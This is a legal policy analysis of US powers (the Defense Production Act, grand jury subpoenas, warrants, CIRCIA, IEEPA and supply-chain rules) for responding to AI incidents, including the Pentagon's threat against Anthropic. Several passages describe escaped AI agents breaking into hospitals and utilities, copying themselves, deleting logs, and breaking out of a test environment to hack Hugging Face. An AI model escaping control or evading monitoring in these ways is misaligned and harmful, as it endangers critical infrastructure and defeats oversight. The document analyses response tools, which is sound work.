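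Another extension seems likely. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (3 December 2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for a further stopgap to 31 March 2027. The September law extended the DPA along with many unrelated programs, and the next one may do the same, although Akin does not mention the DPA among the requests. In June, Representative Gary Palmer proposed an extension to 2031, but it had not become law by September.

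The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that don't expire: the limit on wage and price controls, the liability protection, the voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investments. The section that defines "national defense" can expire, so after a lapse officials could still approve agreements to help provide for the national defense but would have no statutory definition of the term.

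If Title I of the DPA lapsed during an AI crisis, the military could still get priority for some equipment under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which lets the President place compulsory orders for military articles and take over the plant of a company that refuses. President George H. W. Bush relied partly on section 18 when the DPA lapsed before the Gulf War of 1991. The power doesn't extend to hospitals or water utilities, so civilian defenders would not get priority.

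### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but a memorandum from Hegseth in January required all its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Hegseth warned that the government would use the DPA if Anthropic refused.

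Hegseth did not specify what he would order. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two possible demands, one for the existing Claude without the contractual limits and one for Anthropic to retrain the model. The Pentagon probably meant the existing model, and its argument would need four premises.

1. Military use of Claude promotes the national defense. Anthropic could hardly deny this, having sold Claude to the Pentagon.
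2. The DPA covers AI models. President Biden had already used the Act's information-gathering section on AI developers, which makes it harder to argue that AI lies outside the law. The President can also designate any technology as "essential to the national defense", and the Act's definition of services then includes developing, delivering and using items based on it.
3. Claude without the restrictions is the same product. The government would point out that the model weights and capabilities do not change. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it offers an unrestricted version to nobody.
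4. The President can set the terms of sale. Under the priorities rules, a company may reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise. The allocation power is more useful to the government, because the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he sees fit.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government, though he agrees with the lawyer Charlie Bullock that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who has documented how little Presidents have used allocation since the Korean War.

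The fourth premise looks weaker to me than Rozenshtein's assessment suggests. Allocating something normally means sharing out a limited supply, but the Pentagon was not short of Claude and wanted to use what it already had for more purposes. A court could accept that the President may attach conditions when he distributes a scarce service and still doubt that he may rewrite a contract when there is no shortage.

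To compel the retraining of Claude, the government would also have to show that retraining counts as a service and that the Act covers work a company doesn't ordinarily do. The definition of services supports the first point because it includes the "development" of a critical technology item. On the second, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the Act does cover such work, and the phrase "capable of their performance" supports their reading, since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold.

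Baker disagrees. If Congress had meant to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation partly supports him, because by default a company may reject orders for items it does not supply or services it does not perform. Rozenshtein also cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they read a vast power into an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court had just used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

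The best precedent for the broad view is from the pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump ordered his health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. But General Motors was already working on ventilators with a specialist company and accepted the contract, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it.

Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to use the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel, but courts might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Anthropic could also argue that training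 is a form of expression and that the First Amendment protects the company from having to express values it rejects. Whether that argument would succeed is an open question.

Hegseth's threat could work without any of this being resolved, as long as it was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Rozenshtein suggests that Anthropic would most likely have complied with a formal order under protest and asked a court to suspend it within days. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic held out. The Pentagon then blacklisted it from military contracts instead. An appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

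### Computing capacity for defenders

The DPA would work best in a crisis where defenders needed computing power. Suppose an escaped AI agent has broken into several hundred hospitals and utilities, and CISA wants thousands of AI chips to search their logs for traces of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that this work protects critical infrastructure, and the government could place a rated order with a cloud company. The company would have to fill that order ahead of other customers' orders, and the Act would protect it from those customers' claims.

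Under the current Defense Production Act, officials could not take over a data center, and they would have to pay for any capacity they used. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Hardware may not be the bottleneck, however. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models refused to process its attack logs. A rated order for one of those models would have given Hugging Face priority access, but the model would still have refused. If a separate filter caused the refusals, the developer could switch it off for one customer, which resembles lifting a contractual limit. If they came from the model's training, the government would again have to ask for a retrained model. In this case the developer would probably agree, since it would be helping the victim of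 an attack, and the DPA would mainly protect it from liability.

### Ordering a fix

In the hospital incident, the vendor is already repairing its own product. A rated order would put the hospitals ahead of the vendor's other customers and give the vendor priority with its suppliers. The order would have a solid legal basis but would help only a little, because the vendor is already cooperating and money or priority can't always make engineers find a fault faster.

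The developer that refuses to withdraw its model is a harder case. The government might order it to produce a version that no longer helps customers attack water systems. The government would be in a better position than the Pentagon would have been in demanding that Claude be retrained. Developers routinely update their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the government could argue that it was ordering more of a service the developer already performs. The developer could reply that it doesn't know how to remove this ability without ruining the model, and the rules require a company to reject a rated order that it cannot fill on time.

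A priority order gets a product to a buyer, so even a successful one might not protect the water systems. If the government bought the repaired version, it would have access to a safer model, but the developer's other customers could go on using the old one. To protect the water systems, officials would have to stop the developer from serving the version it already sells.

### Ordering a developer to stop

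Congress wrote the DPA to get companies to produce more. Its long title, in govinfo's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, describes measures to "facilitate the production of goods and services" for national security. The priorities power depends on a contract or order for something, so it gives the President no obvious way to make a company stop production.

An official might place a rated order for all the computing capacity the developer uses to run the model, leaving none for anyone else. The government would have to pay for it, perhaps at enormous cost, and the developer could rent more elsewhere. A judge would also notice that the government had no use for the capacity.

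The government has a better argument under its allocation power. Protecting water systems is national defense, and a model that customers reach over the internet is a service. If the President may allocate services to whatever extent he considers necessary, he can give some users none. Commerce's regulation supports this argument because it allows an allocation directive to require a company to stop or reduce production, or to prohibit the use of selected services. The government would do best to reserve the model for vetted defenders of water systems, because that would still distribute a service, while a total ban would not.

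Wartime practice supports this reading. The DPA's allocation language closely follows the Second War Powers Act of 1942, under which officials closed most American gold mines that October. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a fuel dealer from receiving oil for resale for about a year because it had violated the rationing rules. The Court reasoned that the power to allocate included the power to withhold supplies from a dealer who would divert them.

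The weakness is that both cases involved shortages. Officials closed the gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals, and the fuel dealer was wasting rationed oil. A dangerous model isn't scarce, and the concern is that too many people can use it. Commerce's regulation reserves allocation for cases where supply is insufficient, or where priority orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption. If the order counts as controlling the general distribution of a material, the President must also find that the material is scarce.

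The government has answers to some of these objections. The 1942 law allowed allocation only when the President was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage. In 1950 Congress left that condition out of the DPA's basic allocation power and required a finding of scarcity only for controlling the general distribution of a "material". Officials could argue that access to a hosted model is a service and needs no such finding. But the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to a product, and the executive order extends the requirement to "applicable services". Commerce could also change its regulation, and in urgent circumstances the DPA allows temporary rules without prior public comment.

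A court would probably reject an allocation order that permanently removed a model from the market. It would turn a law about allocating supplies into a general power to ban products, the kind of expansion the major questions doctrine is meant to prevent. A short restriction during a live attack, with access preserved for defenders, would be more likely to survive. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic would not help the government here, because Hegseth was using the Act to expand a model's use.

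The case for allocation is stronger if the target is the computers. The escaped agent in the earlier incident runs on servers in a data center, which counts as a "facility" under the Act, and AI computing capacity is often scarce. The President could direct the data center to turn those servers over to investigators, and the agent would lose them as a side effect. This would work only if officials knew which servers the agent was using and whether it had copied itself elsewhere. If criminals run copies of an open-weight model on their own machines, no single company controls the supply, so the President would have nobody to send a useful allocation order to.

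## Compelling logs, weights and technical information during an incident

Before officials can take servers away from an escaped agent, they have to find them. Companies hold most of the information they would need, and a company may be slow to share it or may not realise that it has it. Officials might demand four different things:

- Activity logs record what an AI system did, including the commands it ran, the accounts it used and the machines it contacted.
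- Customer data are the messages and files that people sent to a model or stored with a cloud company.
- A technical explanation is an account from the company's engineers of how the model works, what it can do and how to stop it.
- The model weights would let investigators run the model themselves.

| What officials want | Best compulsory tool | Likely speed | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
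| Activity logs | Grand jury subpoena or search warrant | Hours to days | Contempt of court; with a warrant, agents take the records themselves |
| Customers' messages and files | Search warrant | Hours to days | The same |
| Technical explanation | Testimony to a grand jury or under the DPA | Days to weeks | Contempt; under the DPA, also a fine or up to a year in prison |
| Model weights | Search warrant, if the weights are evidence of a crime | Hours if agents can find a copy, much longer if the developer fights in court | Agents take a copy themselves |

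### Criminal investigations

Federal prosecutors have the fastest tools because they can issue a grand jury subpoena for documents, data or testimony without asking a judge. Recipients usually get a week or more to respond, but Justice Department policy allows a "forthwith" subpoena, which demands immediate compliance, when someone might destroy evidence. A court can hold those who refuse in contempt, fining a company daily or jailing a witness for up to 18 months.

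A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can apply by telephone and agents can search the same day, so the company can usually object only afterwards. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the police may search premises even if they don't suspect the owner of a crime. That would include a data center whose customer has lost control of an agent.

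An AI agent that breaks into computers on its own may not fit the main federal hacking statute, which punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission. The agent isn't a person, and the firm running it may not have intended the break-in. On the first day, the break-in would look like ordinary hacking, and a judge would probably grant a warrant. Later warrants could be harder to get as evidence builds up that nobody intended the attack. A grand jury has more freedom, because the Supreme Court has said it may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

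Grand jury secrecy limits how useful grand jury material is to defenders. Prosecutors can show it to CISA technicians who are helping with the criminal case, but generally can't give it to CISA to warn other victims. Records that agents obtain with a warrant don't carry that restriction.

### Customer data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that offer communications or computing services to the public can give their customers' data to the government. Investigators normally need a warrant for the content of messages and files, but a subpoena is enough for basic account records, such as a customer's name, payment details and connection times.

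The Act has two exceptions that matter in an emergency. A customer can consent to disclosure, and a provider can choose to hand over data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators don't need a judge to make a provider preserve its existing records for 90 days while they get a subpoena or warrant.

It is not settled how far the Stored Communications Act protects conversations with a chatbot. When a company stores or processes data for customers, the Act protects the content only if the company may access it solely to provide those services. Conversations that a developer also uses to train its models might therefore not be protected. Investigators who relied on that argument to skip a warrant would risk having a court exclude the evidence under the Fourth Amendment, so getting a warrant would be safer.

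A developer's records of its own tests are easier to obtain because they contain no customer messages. OpenAI could give investigators its logs of the July attack on Hugging Face without breaching the Act. Modal, the cloud company whose customer's container the agents took over, would normally have needed the customer's consent or a warrant to disclose the container's contents.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

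The broadest civil power is section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect records, premises and property. Executive Order 13603 delegates this authority to the agencies that carry out the rest of the Act, so an official could use it to get logs and make an engineer explain a model under oath.

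Information demanded under the Defense Production Act (DPA) must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security could say that she needs a cloud company's logs to decide whether to issue a rated order for computing capacity. A demand whose only purpose was to catch an intruder would be harder to justify. An official must also define the scope of the inquiry in advance and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. These steps could delay the demand in the first days of a crisis.

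Wilful refusal is a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a rated order. The government can also ask a district court to order compliance and can seek contempt penalties if the company disobeys. An individual engineer, unlike a company, can invoke the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. The DPA once granted immunity to witnesses it forced to testify, but Congress removed that provision in 1970, so the government would now have to get immunity for him under a general statute.

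It is unclear whether section 705 would survive another lapse in the DPA. The section gives the President the power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But section 705 is not among the provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as exempt from the expiry date. A company that received a subpoena during a lapse would argue that the section had expired with the rest. The government would reply that this reading makes the two-year clause pointless.

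The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and bar the President from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information. The privacy rule could make it much harder to obtain logs during an incident, since they are often full of personal details. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

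### The AI reporting duty of 2023

The government has used section 705 for AI on a large scale once. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that probably no model had reached at the time, and to very large computing clusters. Companies had to describe their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, but the order did not require them to hand over the weights.

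In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel developers to report. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing work covered by the rule or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

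Technology trade groups and Republican politicians objected that Congress had written section 705 for administering the DPA, and that the government had no plan to buy or allocate AI models. They also argued that an industry survey is a one-off study, whereas quarterly reports with no end date amount to regulation. The government's best answer was a 2003 amendment that lets the President gather information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The section also expressly mentions requiring reports. I think the text favoured the government on whether it could require companies to report, but the critics had a better point about how long it could keep doing so.

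No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later President could revive the duty.

Quarterly reports would have been too slow to help during an incident, but they would have told officials in advance which companies held dangerous models and whom to call. Without them, officials have to work that out during the incident.

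### CISA's subpoena

Congress lets CISA issue administrative subpoenas only to identify the owners of vulnerable industrial computers so that it can warn them. CISA needs this power because its staff sometimes find such a computer on the internet and can't tell who owns it. The internet provider knows, but federal privacy law generally stops it from telling the government without legal process, as CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains.

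According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, its analysts must have reason to believe that the weakness relates to critical infrastructure and affects a covered device or system, and they must be unable to identify the owner. SC Media reports that one subpoena can cover at most 20 devices and cannot cover home computers or phones, and that Congress expected CISA to use the power as a last resort.

In the escaped-agent incident, CISA could use a subpoena to find a small water utility whose exposed control system the agent was likely to attack next, but not to get the agent's logs or an explanation from the developer.

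### The unfinished federal reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will give CISA much more information, but its main duties don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

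The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. It would generally cover companies in 16 critical sectors, including health care, energy and information technology, unless they count as small businesses. Covered companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

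If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. The U.S. Code lets it issue a subpoena if it has no adequate answer after 72 hours. A company that ignores the subpoena can be taken to court and held in contempt. At the earliest, the subpoena would come about six days after the company realised it had a problem, because the company has three days to report and three more to answer the request. The July attack on Hugging Face was shorter than that, at about five days.

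The rule also seems to put the reporting duty on the wrong company for some AI incidents. A company must report incidents it experiences, so Hugging Face would have had to report the July break-in if the rule had covered it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report it. Its agents broke out of its own test environment, which arguably endangered its systems "without lawful authority", but most of the harm happened elsewhere.

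Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends mostly on companies sharing information voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share threat data. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law has lapsed twice since autumn 2025 and that Congress has extended it only into December. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the law.

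### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can send a company a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, asking in detail how the company trained its models, handled false statements about people and responded to a security failure. Officials would want similar technical explanations after an incident.

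An FTC civil investigative demand would rarely produce information in time to help during an incident. The recipient can petition the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, normally within 20 days, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. The company faces contempt penalties only if it disobeys the court's order. The FTC can also issue a demand only when it is investigating a possible violation of the laws it enforces, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

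### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the company determines, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027.

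The deadlines apply only to a narrowly defined set of incidents. In New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does the theft of weights. A "catastrophic risk" means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's list also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless that happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

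The July break-in probably wouldn't have qualified under most of these categories, since nobody reported injuries and the agents took code, not weights. Only the deception category might have fit, but OpenAI could have replied that the agents were taking part in a hacking test.

These laws also require only a short report, not logs or access to staff. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, so researchers and other potential victims may never see them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports confidentially through a platform that financial regulators already use.

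### Model weights

No US statute expressly requires a company to give the government a working copy of a model, so American officials would have to rely on general powers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission seek access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

A search warrant is the strongest of these powers. Federal rules let officers seize information as well as objects, including property used to commit a crime. If an AI agent is attacking hospitals from a rented server, its weights are evidence in much the same way as a burglar's tools. A grand jury can also subpoena data, but the developer could ask a judge to quash the subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive before handing anything over.

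Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is less suitable for obtaining model weights. A government lawyer could argue that weights are "information", or that the power to inspect property covers them. But a working copy is worth billions of dollars and lets its holder do everything the model can do, so taking one is closer to acquiring a product than to learning about it. The DPA no longer includes a power to requisition property, and a court might conclude that officials were trying to restore that power through a clause about records. The government would have a better case for testing the model on the developer's own machines. Even then, the company could probably insist on a warrant before it let inspectors into its offices, because the Supreme Court has applied the Fourth Amendment to inspections of businesses.

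The company's trade-secret objection would probably affect the conditions of disclosure more than the obligation to disclose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality, but it did not forbid the disclosure. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and section 705 has its own confidentiality rule, although the President can override it in the interest of national defense.

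Some courts have held that computer code is speech, and a developer might also argue that weights are. This argument seems weak against a subpoena, since courts routinely order people to produce letters and diaries, which are plainly speech. It has more force when the state demands opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A factual account of how a model got into a hospital's network is quite different from an opinion of that kind.

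The best objection to handing over weights is practical. Every extra copy could be stolen, and a government copy of a dangerous model would be an attractive target for spies. The weights are also of little use without the developer's software, suitable chips and people who know how to run them. If investigators only want to find out how the model behaves, access through the developer would usually be faster and safer. They would need their own copy mainly if they distrusted the developer or if it had lost control of the model.

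### The escaped agent, hour by hour

Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital discovers an intruder on its network and calls the FBI. The hospital can hand over its own logs within the first hour, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't stop an organization from sharing records of an attack on itself. The logs lead to a commercial data center.

By the second hour, the FBI can require the data center to preserve its records. If the intrusion is endangering patients, the data center may also voluntarily disclose its records immediately. The FBI's demand covers only existing records, and an AI agent that controls the servers might delete files before anyone copies them.

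By about the sixth hour, a forthwith subpoena could identify the firm that leases the servers. The firm checks its monitoring and finds nothing wrong, but it might still consent to a search, in which case agents could start copying the servers that evening. If it refuses, prosecutors can use the hospital's logs to apply for a warrant by telephone, and agents might be inside the data center by the next morning.

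On the second day, investigators would probably have both the logs and the weights, since the model runs on those servers. Seizing the machines would also switch off that copy of the model. Investigators would then need the developer's engineers to tell them whether the agent is likely to have copied itself and what traces to look for. The engineers would probably help voluntarily. If they didn't, a grand jury could call them within days, while a demand under section 705 would probably take longer to prepare.

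If the CIRCIA rule were in force, the hospital would have to report to CISA within 72 hours. Many of the other victims would not report, because they think they have been paying consultants. Even after New York's law takes effect, the leasing firm would not have to report to the state, because it did not train the model. The developer might have to, but only if it had learned what its licensed copy was doing and somebody had been hurt.

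Each copy on another server would require a new search. A 2018 law requires American cloud companies to produce data they store abroad. If the agent has moved to a foreign company's server and the company won't cooperate, investigators would normally have to ask its government for help under a treaty, which often takes months.

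## Blocking foreign AI models and services under IEEPA and supply-chain rules

IEEPA lets the President forbid people in the United States to deal with a foreign AI company, though American officials cannot order that company to switch off its model. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) ranks IEEPA third among the laws that officials might use to oversee advanced AI, behind the DPA and export controls. Blocking can badly hurt a foreign service that needs American customers and servers, but it has very little effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

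### The trigger and the reach

IEEPA applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President can use these powers only against the threat named in his emergency declaration and not "for any other purpose".

In the third test incident, American criminals misuse a foreign open-weight model, so the threat is partly foreign and partly domestic. The government would argue that the model is a substantial part of the threat's source. It would probably win, because courts have almost always deferred to a President's judgment that an emergency exists.

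After the declaration, the President can act on property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", if the property or the person dealing with it is under US jurisdiction. Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts, services and copyrights. An American company's subscription to a Chinese model would be covered because the Chinese developer has an interest in the contract.

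Besides prohibiting transactions, the President can use IEEPA to block property while an investigation is still going on, which would help in the first days of a crisis. He can also "direct and compel" transactions. In 1981, to end the Iranian hostage crisis, the US government made American banks transfer Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers. By the same reasoning, the President might make a US data center hand over servers that a foreign developer was renting. He can confiscate foreign property outright only during armed hostilities, or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals.

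IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A civil penalty can reach $250,000, which rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government can also demand records and sworn reports about any transaction IEEPA covers, so officials could question a foreign developer's American hosting company without relying on the DPA.

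The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but Congress wrote the law to let the president block foreign dealings.

### Two emergencies that already exist

An AI order might not need a new declaration, because Presidents have kept two relevant emergencies going for years.

In April 2015, President Obama issued Executive Order 13694, which declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity. The order lets the Treasury freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad, and of those who give them material support. In February 2025 the Treasury used this authority against Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to a ransomware gang. The threat of similar sanctions might persuade a foreign hosting company to remove an escaped AI agent. The order would be much harder to use against a developer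 that only published a model, since the Treasury would have to show that publishing it amounted to supporting an attack.

President Trump declared the other emergency in Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, which concerns information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from foreign adversaries. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving such technology. Commerce can act before an attack occurs, but only if the supplier has a link to an adversary.

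Neither order would cover a French open-weight model that American criminals were misusing, because their attacks would not come from abroad and France is not a foreign adversary. To block it, the President would need to declare a new emergency, which he could do in a day.

### How Commerce reviews a transaction

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) made final the ICTS rules that the department had issued on an interim basis in January 2021. A review has four main steps:

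1. Commerce identifies a covered transaction. This can be the purchase, import, installation or use of a product or service, among other dealings, and the technologies that the rules cover include AI.
2. It establishes a link to a foreign adversary, such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. A privately owned Chinese company qualifies because it is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it is enough that such a company "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" the technology.
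3. After consulting other agencies, the Secretary of Commerce makes an Initial Determination, which proposes either a prohibition or measures to reduce the risk. The companies have 30 days to respond and can offer safeguards of their own.
4. The Secretary makes a Final Determination that prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions. CustomsMobile's *Final Determination*, a copy of the relevant rule, gives a deadline of 180 days from the Initial Determination, which the Secretary can extend.

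Commerce can also issue rules covering a whole class of transactions. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* listed only one such rule, which covered connected vehicles, not AI models.

### The ban on Kaspersky

Commerce issued its first Final Determination in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Department of Homeland Security had barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products in 2017, but private customers could still buy them. The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in 2021, so the review took about three years.

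Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to cooperate. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer and installs new code through its updates, so a hostile government could use it to steal data or plant malware. Commerce judged the safeguards Kaspersky offered inadequate.

The ban required Kaspersky to stop signing up American customers on 20 July 2024 and to stop sending updates to existing ones on 29 September. Commerce did not penalise people who kept the software, but antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats. Kaspersky closed its American business and transferred its customers to another product, which installed itself on many of their computers.

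Commerce had leverage over Kaspersky because the company's customers depended on a continuing service. Users of a hosted AI model do too, but downloaded weights keep working without any contact with the developer. The ICTS timetable would also be a problem in an emergency, because the Secretary could move much faster than in the Kaspersky case but would still have to give the companies 30 days to respond. The President could avoid the ICTS procedure by issuing an order directly under IEEPA.

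Commerce's ban on Kaspersky did not cover the company's training, threat reports and advice that were "purely informational or educational", which avoided a conflict with the most important exception in IEEPA.

### The exception for information

The Berman Amendment prevents the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information. Congress passed it in 1988 to protect books, films and similar materials from embargoes, and broadened it in 1994, according to Justia's notes on the statute. It now covers "any information or informational materials" in any format, including CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds.

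The exception defeated the government's first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app, and Commerce ordered American companies to stop distributing and hosting it. The government argued that the order regulated business services, not videos. Two federal judges blocked the ban, reasoning that it would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging films, photographs and other protected material with people abroad.

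A developer could make a similar argument about AI. Model weights are a file of numbers that developers often publish alongside research papers, and the exception applies regardless of format. A model's output is mostly text and images, which the exception plainly covers in other settings. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, calls both the model and its outputs "arguably informational materials". One company made the same argument in a lawsuit against that order.

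The government's best answer is that a model is a tool rather than information. Unlike a novel, a downloaded AI agent can carry out tasks, such as breaking into a hospital's computer network. If every useful file counted as information, the exception would protect all software, and the Kaspersky ban would have been unlawful too. This argument is persuasive for an agent that uses other software but weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions.

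Treasury's regulations give the government another argument, because they limit IEEPA's exception for informational materials to those that already exist when the transaction takes place. An answer that a model writes for a customer doesn't exist until the customer asks. A court that accepted this limit could let the government block a hosted service while protecting finished weights. But a court might reject the limit, since the TikTok rulings protected videos that users had yet to make.

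The Berman Amendment does not protect exports that the government restricts under certain other laws. This exception covers only exports, so it would not help the government block a foreign model from entering the country. The legal objections are therefore strongest for published weights, which are also the hardest to block in practice.

### A statute written for TikTok

Congress dealt with TikTok by passing a separate law in April 2024, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app. After that, app stores and hosting companies that continued to support it would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Berman Amendment did not apply to the new law because it limits the president's powers under IEEPA. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

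The President can apply the same law to other apps from adversary countries, but it probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot. An app qualifies only if it has more than a million monthly users and lets them see other users' content. DeepSeek's chatbot, the best-known Chinese one, mainly shows people their own conversations. The law is also slow. The President must notify the public and report to Congress at least 30 days before designating an app, and the owner then has 270 days to sell.

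Congress could write a similar law for AI services, with shorter deadlines and a definition that fits them. It has strong reason to do so before a crisis, because nearly four years passed between Trump's TikTok order and the 2024 Act.

### What Washington has done about DeepSeek

By late 2026 the federal government had removed DeepSeek from many of its own computers but had not banned it for the public. The Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block access in January 2025, and Commerce bureaus banned the app from government devices that March. Congress restricted its use on intelligence systems in December 2025, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

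On 24 July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. He acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the earlier ban on Kaspersky in federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act covers what the government buys and uses, so invoking it does not require a national emergency. Mullin's reasons included that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China and that its iPhone app has security flaws.

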